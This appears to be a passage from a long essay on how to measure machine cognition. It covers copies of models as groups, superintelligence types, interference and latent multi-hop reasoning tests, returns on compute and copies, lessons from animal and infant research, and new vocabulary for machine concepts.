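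This works because each weight has the same function in every copy. No two brains have the same connections, so copying connection strengths from one brain to another would be useless. People have to put what they know into words instead, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, as much as 160 billion such sentences. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because much of what one copy adds to the weights repeats what other copies add, but language still clearly carries much less information.

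Hinton's argument applies mainly to training, because agents' weights normally stay fixed while they work. A developer can later train the next model on the agents' records, and every copy of that model will then benefit. Mestre feared that what he told one copy of Claude could become part of all later ones in this way.

Agents also have the advantage over people that many copies can start from what one copy has already read. An operator can let one copy read a long contract, save the resulting vectors and start 50 copies from that point, each with a different question. A new colleague would have to read the contract first, and Brooks gave the time that newcomers need to catch up as another reason why adding people to a late project makes it later.

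### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly surpass people. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

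The three help with different problems. A faster system finishes each step sooner, so speed helps even when the steps have to run in order. In Bostrom's example, a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, as Anthropic's biologists are doing now. Bostrom expects collective superintelligence to be best at problems that divide easily into parts, the kind of problem on which the teams in the study by Kim and colleagues did well. Quality matters most for problems that the existing system has no chance of solving, because a thousand copies of it would have no chance either.

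Comparing many attempts by a weaker model with one by a stronger model shows how far quantity can replace quality. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved slightly more problems than one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the programming problems that the Pythia models could not solve, even 10,000 attempts achieved less than one by a model that could solve some of them. How far extra attempts can make up for a weaker model depends on the problem and on whether anything can check the answers.

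Bostrom also notes that each kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the others. Something like this already happens on a small scale in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The chance of success per attempt may rise from 1% to 50%, so a large number of attempts during training improves the quality of each attempt afterwards. But if the chance starts at zero, training has no successes to reward.

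The view that machines perform familiar operations, only with better equipment, fits gains from speed and extra copies much better than gains in the quality of thinking. Even for extra copies, the theory of human groups needs changes when the members are identical.

### Groups whose members are identical

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying how companies grow to understand how teams of agents grow. A growing company first benefits from its size, for example by spreading fixed costs, and later loses efficiency as coordination gets harder. The paper suggests asking what one more agent adds and what it costs. This idea carries over well from companies to agents because it doesn't depend on whether the members differ from one another. The rising cost per agent in the web study is one example.

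The benefits of dividing labour carry over only partly to identical copies of a model. Two people gain by dividing work when each is better at something, or becomes better through practice. Identical copies start with the same abilities, and with fixed weights they don't develop lasting differences. If one copy acts as a lawyer and another as an accountant, both have the same knowledge of law and accounting. They can still gain by working at the same time, and each can fill its input with material for its own part of the job.

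The wisdom of crowds carries over worst. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their errors partly cancel out, so the average is often better than most of the guesses. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, a group of $n$ is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent members. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand members are worth about five, and no number of extra members could raise that above five. People's errors are correlated too, since they read the same newspapers, but copies of a model have also had exactly the same education.

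Duplicated work in agent teams provides some evidence that copies of a model tend to miss the same things. Kim and colleagues found that more than one agent did the same work on between 41% and 50% of subtasks in their teams. If a second opinion from the same model were as useful as one from a new person, so much overlap should have caught many mistakes. The benefit was small, and much weaker than the effect of inefficiency on tasks with many tools. However, this may also be because the agents had few steps left for checking one another's work.

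The ten reruns of the DNA search are more direct evidence. Random token sampling gave the agents many chances to do something different, but they still left the same DNA unread. An operator can make copies differ more by giving them different instructions, or can add models from other companies. Instructions only help if they send some copies where the others wouldn't look, and before September 2026 hardly anyone outside a few laboratories knew where that was.

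## What a science of machine cognition would need to measure

The ten reruns of the DNA search were useful because Anthropic's researchers kept the task the same and counted how often the agents succeeded. Many disputes about machine cognition also depend on quantities that researchers could measure. For instance, they could test whether a model has a bottleneck by measuring how much worse it does one task while doing another. Most of the disagreements among researchers involve five quantities.

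| Quantity | Unit | Procedure | Main confound | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks handled at once | Points of joint success lost | Give the tasks alone, then together | Longer prompts are harder anyway | Procedures published, cost formula assembled here |
| Unwritten serial steps | Hops, or circuit depth | Ask chained questions without written reasoning, or trace the longest path through the model | Memorised shortcuts, or disputes over which steps are readable | Published |
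| Return on compute | Points gained per doubling of tokens | Give one model the same tasks with different budgets | The gain depends on the task | Assembled here |
| Return on copies | Independent attempts that would do as well | Compare many copies with one | Some problems are hard for every system | Assembled here |
| Prediction between tasks | Correlation at equal general ability | Give many models both tasks | Better models do better at nearly everything | Published |

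The measures assembled here combine published ingredients, and they need testing before anyone relies on them.

### Two tasks at once

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gets 95% of arithmetic questions right when they are its only task, and 95% of questions about a short story. If neither task affects the other and the errors are independent, the model should get both right in

$$0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$$

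of trials that combine them. Suppose it gets both right in only 80%. The interference cost is then about 10 percentage points.

Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on each of two tasks done separately, but succeeds at both only 80% of the time when it does them together. The model must have become worse at one task or both. Dependence between the errors can't explain the gap, because if each task still failed 5% of the time, at least 90% of trials would have no error, even if the two kinds of failure never coincided. Easy tasks make this inference possible. With a success rate of 70% on each task, joint success could be anywhere from 40% to 70% without any interference, depending on how often the failures coincide.

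To find out how many tasks a system can handle at once, researchers could keep adding tasks until performance on the individual tasks drops by more than an agreed amount. A lower chance of completing every task isn't enough to show interference, because four tasks that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed only 81% of the time even if they didn't affect each other.

The added task also makes the prompt longer, which can lower scores by itself. Researchers can control for this by testing each task with an equally long passage that requires no work. If that passage alone lowered both scores to 93%, the expected joint rate would be 86.5%, and the shortfall from that rate would shrink to 6.5 points.

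*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way to add a task to a prompt. The model must remember the words "TIGER, RED, JULY", count how often "the" appears, or multiply 34 by 26 without showing the work, and report the result at the end.

A poor baseline can make interference look much larger than it is. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved 93% of single school mathematics problems but only 27% of sets of three when it also had to follow a formatting instruction. If a set counts as solved only when all three answers are right, we would expect about 80% from the single-problem accuracy alone. The right baseline, which is missing, is accuracy on the same sets without the instruction. On multiple-choice exam questions, where the conditions compared were more alike, a DeepSeek model's accuracy fell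 from 77.8% to 68.4%.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, used better controls. They gave models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. A model's *counting capacity* is the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, though a person with a pencil could keep counting indefinitely.

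Dai and Fan then had two models count while doing a second task. Control tasks of matched length left counting capacity at 90% to 103% of normal. Following a chain of links cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67%, and applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81%, though the matched control alone cut it to 91%. Another task seemed to lower capacity by 36% in one model and 28% in the other, but the effect disappeared when the researchers ran the test five times. The experiments therefore found interference only in narrow cases, and they don't show whether the tasks compete for one shared resource.

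Researchers need to score both tasks. With the grid rule, Claude Sonnet 5 kept most of its counting capacity but got only 65% of the grids right. Scoring only the counting would have missed most of the drop in performance.

### Steps that a model doesn't write down

Silent reasoning is measured behaviourally in *hops*, the facts a model must look up in sequence, each depending on the one before. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt made up many such questions and required immediate answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. GPT-6 Astra has since managed four or five hops in Subramani's less systematic test.

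A model might skip a hop if it has memorised the combination of facts. Greenblatt therefore combined unrelated facts and made sure that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Scores still depended on the choice of facts. Switching to better-known facts raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 31% to 52% and lowered Gemini's from 60% to 53%. Hops are also hard to count. The phrase "17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that a model may not need a separate step to identify him, and Subramani suspects that the hop counts on one of the study's charts are off by one.

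A useful control is a question that requires the same number of facts but in no particular order, such as the sum of several people's ages at death. Models did better on these sums than on chains of the same length, but by less than Greenblatt had expected, so part of the difficulty seems to be recalling several facts at once. When Greenblatt put all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered three-hop questions perfectly.

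Smaller models may fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters on a two-hop question about birth years, stated in seven short sentences. Transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text came first. Small models that researchers can train themselves are therefore an unreliable guide to what the leading systems do without writing out their reasoning.

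The structural unit is circuit depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a model's work into simple operations with at most two inputs and count the operations on the longest path between readable steps. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, they calculate a depth of at most

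$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations to a path of more than 4,000.

This calculation requires deciding which steps people can read. DiffusionGemma repeatedly revises a whole block of text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* finds that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the intermediate versions are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues leave less to dispute by using a fixed rule that developers can apply before training begins.

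Researchers should report a model's depth together with the number of hops it can manage. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that failed multi-step questions because they completed the first hop in too late a layer. Rerunning part of the computation could correct these errors. So two models with the same depth could manage different numbers of hops, depending on where they store their facts.

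### What extra compute and copies buy

If a model's score rises from 60% to 72% when its budget grows from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, it gains four points each time the budget doubles. This rate is specific to a model and a kind of task, and it can be zero. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, nearly eight doublings, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. However, three models they tested on chains of links and similar tasks handled loads up to several times their counting capacity. Dai and Fan suggest that a chain of thought helps when the model can tie each note to a place in the text, which it can't do when all the items look the same.

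The way a task is presented also affects scores. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a set of 480 simple puzzles in which a hidden rule changes a pattern of coloured squares. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium lifted its score from 68.3% to 77.1% when numbers stood for the colours, but not when the puzzles were images (6.7% and 5.6%). OpenAI doesn't publish the token budgets for these settings, so nobody outside the company can convert the gain into percentage points per doubling of the token budget.

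For copies, the sampling formula gives the success rate that independent attempts should reach. Turned round, it gives the number of independent attempts that a group is worth. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, provide a good example. They asked a Gemma model to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts succeeded only about 20% of the time. The equivalent number of random guesses is

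$$\frac{\ln(1-0.20)}{\ln(1-\tfrac{1}{9})} \approx 1.9.$$

A hundred attempts were worth about two.

On real tasks, a low figure could mean that the copies share a bias or that some problems are hard in general. Replacing half the copies with a different model of similar strength would help separate these explanations. If the mixed group solves many more problems, shared bias is the more likely cause. Researchers also need to say whether anything checks the answers.

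### From one task to another

A test score is most useful if it predicts something beyond the test. More capable models do better at nearly everything, so the useful figure is the correlation between the score and other results among models of equal general ability. The demand scales address the same problem by rating what each question requires.

Dai and Fan see counting as the simplest case of keeping a running summary in which every step matters, something an agent may need to do on a long job. Of the public benchmarks they examined, only METR's time horizon still correlated with counting capacity after they controlled for general ability. This fits their idea, but with several benchmarks tested, one correlation could have held up by chance, and they present the link as a hypothesis. A stronger test would be to train a model to count further and see whether it can then finish longer jobs.

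Changing the symbols in a test also helps check whether it measures a lasting property of a model. One leading model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by a section sign (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance and the format for only 6%. Counting capacity is therefore fairly useful for ranking models that differ widely, but poor as an absolute measure.

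### Which system to test

All these measurements depend on what counts as the system. A forward pass is the natural unit for silent reasoning and for the J-space results, although Astra's internal loops make it unclear what counts as one pass. Measuring return on compute requires a whole answer, and measuring return on copies requires a team. An employer will usually want to test an agent together with its tools.

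Burnell and colleagues argue for testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor measure of the product that people use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and psychologists still test the whole person.

They acknowledge that the intelligence we attribute to a model will depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the Internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score reflects how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

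Giving people the same tools as an AI system, as Burnell and colleagues propose, makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show which part of the system produced its score. To find out, researchers have to remove parts and test again. When Beger and colleagues let o3 write and run Python programs, its score at medium effort on puzzles shown as images rose from 5.6% to 29.2%, while its score on the numerical versions hardly changed. The programs often used image-processing software, so they mostly made up for poor vision. Whole-system tests are the right basis for deciding whether to use a product, but researchers developing a theory of machine cognition also need the scores with parts removed.

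### Methods from research on animals and infants

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, August 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the field lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She suggests adapting the methods psychologists have long used to study babies and animals, which also can't explain themselves. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits, test rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate competence from performance, and study failures.

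Clever Hans was a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then discovered that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

Infant research shows how long such checking can take. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all reached for the helper. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original team replied with new experiments in 2015, and a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says such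 exchanges are rare in AI research, where reviewers tend to dismiss repeat studies as lacking novelty.

A control of this kind reversed one comparison between people and language models. In a sentence that begins "The keys that the man near the cabinets", the next verb must be singular, such as "holds", to match "man", although the other two nouns are plural. Earlier studies had found that people handled such sentences better than models. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the people had done 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received no instructions or examples.

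Lampinen put two correct, easier sentences before each question. With these examples, DeepMind's Chinchilla model made fewer errors than people in every condition, and so did a model a tenth of its size. Without them, Chinchilla had done worse than chance in two conditions. The human data also suggested that people were near chance when they first saw the hardest sentences. The comparison was still imperfect because the people read Italian and the models English, but the original gap came largely from unequal preparation.

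### Competence without a human template

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and *competence* as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student can perform badly because of nerves. They argue that AI researchers readily question whether a model's successes show competence, but too often assume that its failures show a lack of it.

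*Auxiliary oversight* is the mistake of overlooking obstacles to a model's performance that are unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet assign a higher probability to the grammatical "every child has studied" than to the ungrammatical "every child have studied". A small token budget can also hide an ability that appears when the model has more tokens for reasoning.

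Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When the researchers shuffled the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the models' reasoning by analogy was not robust. Other researchers reply that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a program to help. Both could be right about different abilities. But a critic of any test can blame a low score on some obstacle, so this defence is convincing only if removing the obstacle restores the score without giving away the answer.

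Looking inside a model can also reveal information that its answers don't. Dai and Fan found that the early layers of six open models still carried some signal of the true count after the models' answers had gone wrong. The signal was no longer exact, so the errors weren't simply failures to report a correct count that the models had stored.

The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that a method unlike ours can't amount to real competence. Competence depends on how widely the method works. A model can add if it uses a general procedure, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it only looks up memorised sums, because it would then fail on new ones.

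This standard helps interpret Beger and colleagues' puzzle results. With Python available, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in numerical form, while people solved 73% from images. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a stated rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. For instance, on a puzzle where people removed the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes by size and then by the numbers standing for their colours. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify another 19% or so of people's rules. If all of those were faulty, people's rate would be close to o3's.

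Beger and colleagues accept that an unusual rule isn't necessarily a bad one. But a rule that uses the colour codes should fail if somebody renumbers the colours, even though the puzzle stays the same. The same team's preliminary tests on related puzzles suggest that models do depend on the standard numbering. This dependence is a better reason to doubt the models' competence than the fact that people think differently.

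On images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often o3 found the intended rule. It stated the rule for 40.0% of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, often because it misjudged the grid's size.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but that a model shouldn't have to resemble humans to count as having an ability. This is their reply to the objection that human cognition is the only proper standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. On their view, researchers can use human cognition to choose tests without making it the standard for interpreting the results.

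### New words for machine concepts

If machines have abilities that people lack, existing words may describe those abilities badly. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms is common and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful but think the underlying assumptions can narrow research, for example by suggesting that a model has to reason in natural language.

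Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines misunderstand. Researchers who find a "sentiment neuron", for example, will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind them to check whether it does. People may be able to learn machine concepts, since four top chess grandmasters have learned some from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program.

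Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents each word. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length requirement when the request used "ensure", but often did when it used the new word. Another new word, which asked for variety, made Gemma's guesses in the number game much more diverse and so increased the value of extra copies for that task.

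Both words were used to teach the machine a human concept. Only one experiment went in the other direction, using a word for what Gemma rates as a good answer. The researchers trained the word on pairs of answers that Gemma had rated high and low. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe. But its average ratings for the two kinds of answer differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. People also learned what the word meant by reading the answers and describing them in ordinary English.

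That supports the objection that our existing words are enough. Hewitt and colleagues answer that long descriptions are clumsy, as anyone who had to do without the word "house" would find. This is a good argument for short names, but a short name can be made from existing words. The term "counting capacity" is plain English, and it is useful because it comes with a procedure that other researchers can repeat.

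Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues instead expect the gap to widen once machines can do things that people can't. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested matched human difficulty patterns more closely. This is mild evidence for convergence, but the tasks were ones people can do, so it has little bearing on abilities beyond ours.

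The method is also limited in practice because the new word is a vector that works in one model, and a model with different weights would need its own version. Researchers would then have to show that the two versions mean the same thing, which requires the kind of comparison between systems that the new vocabulary was supposed to make easier.
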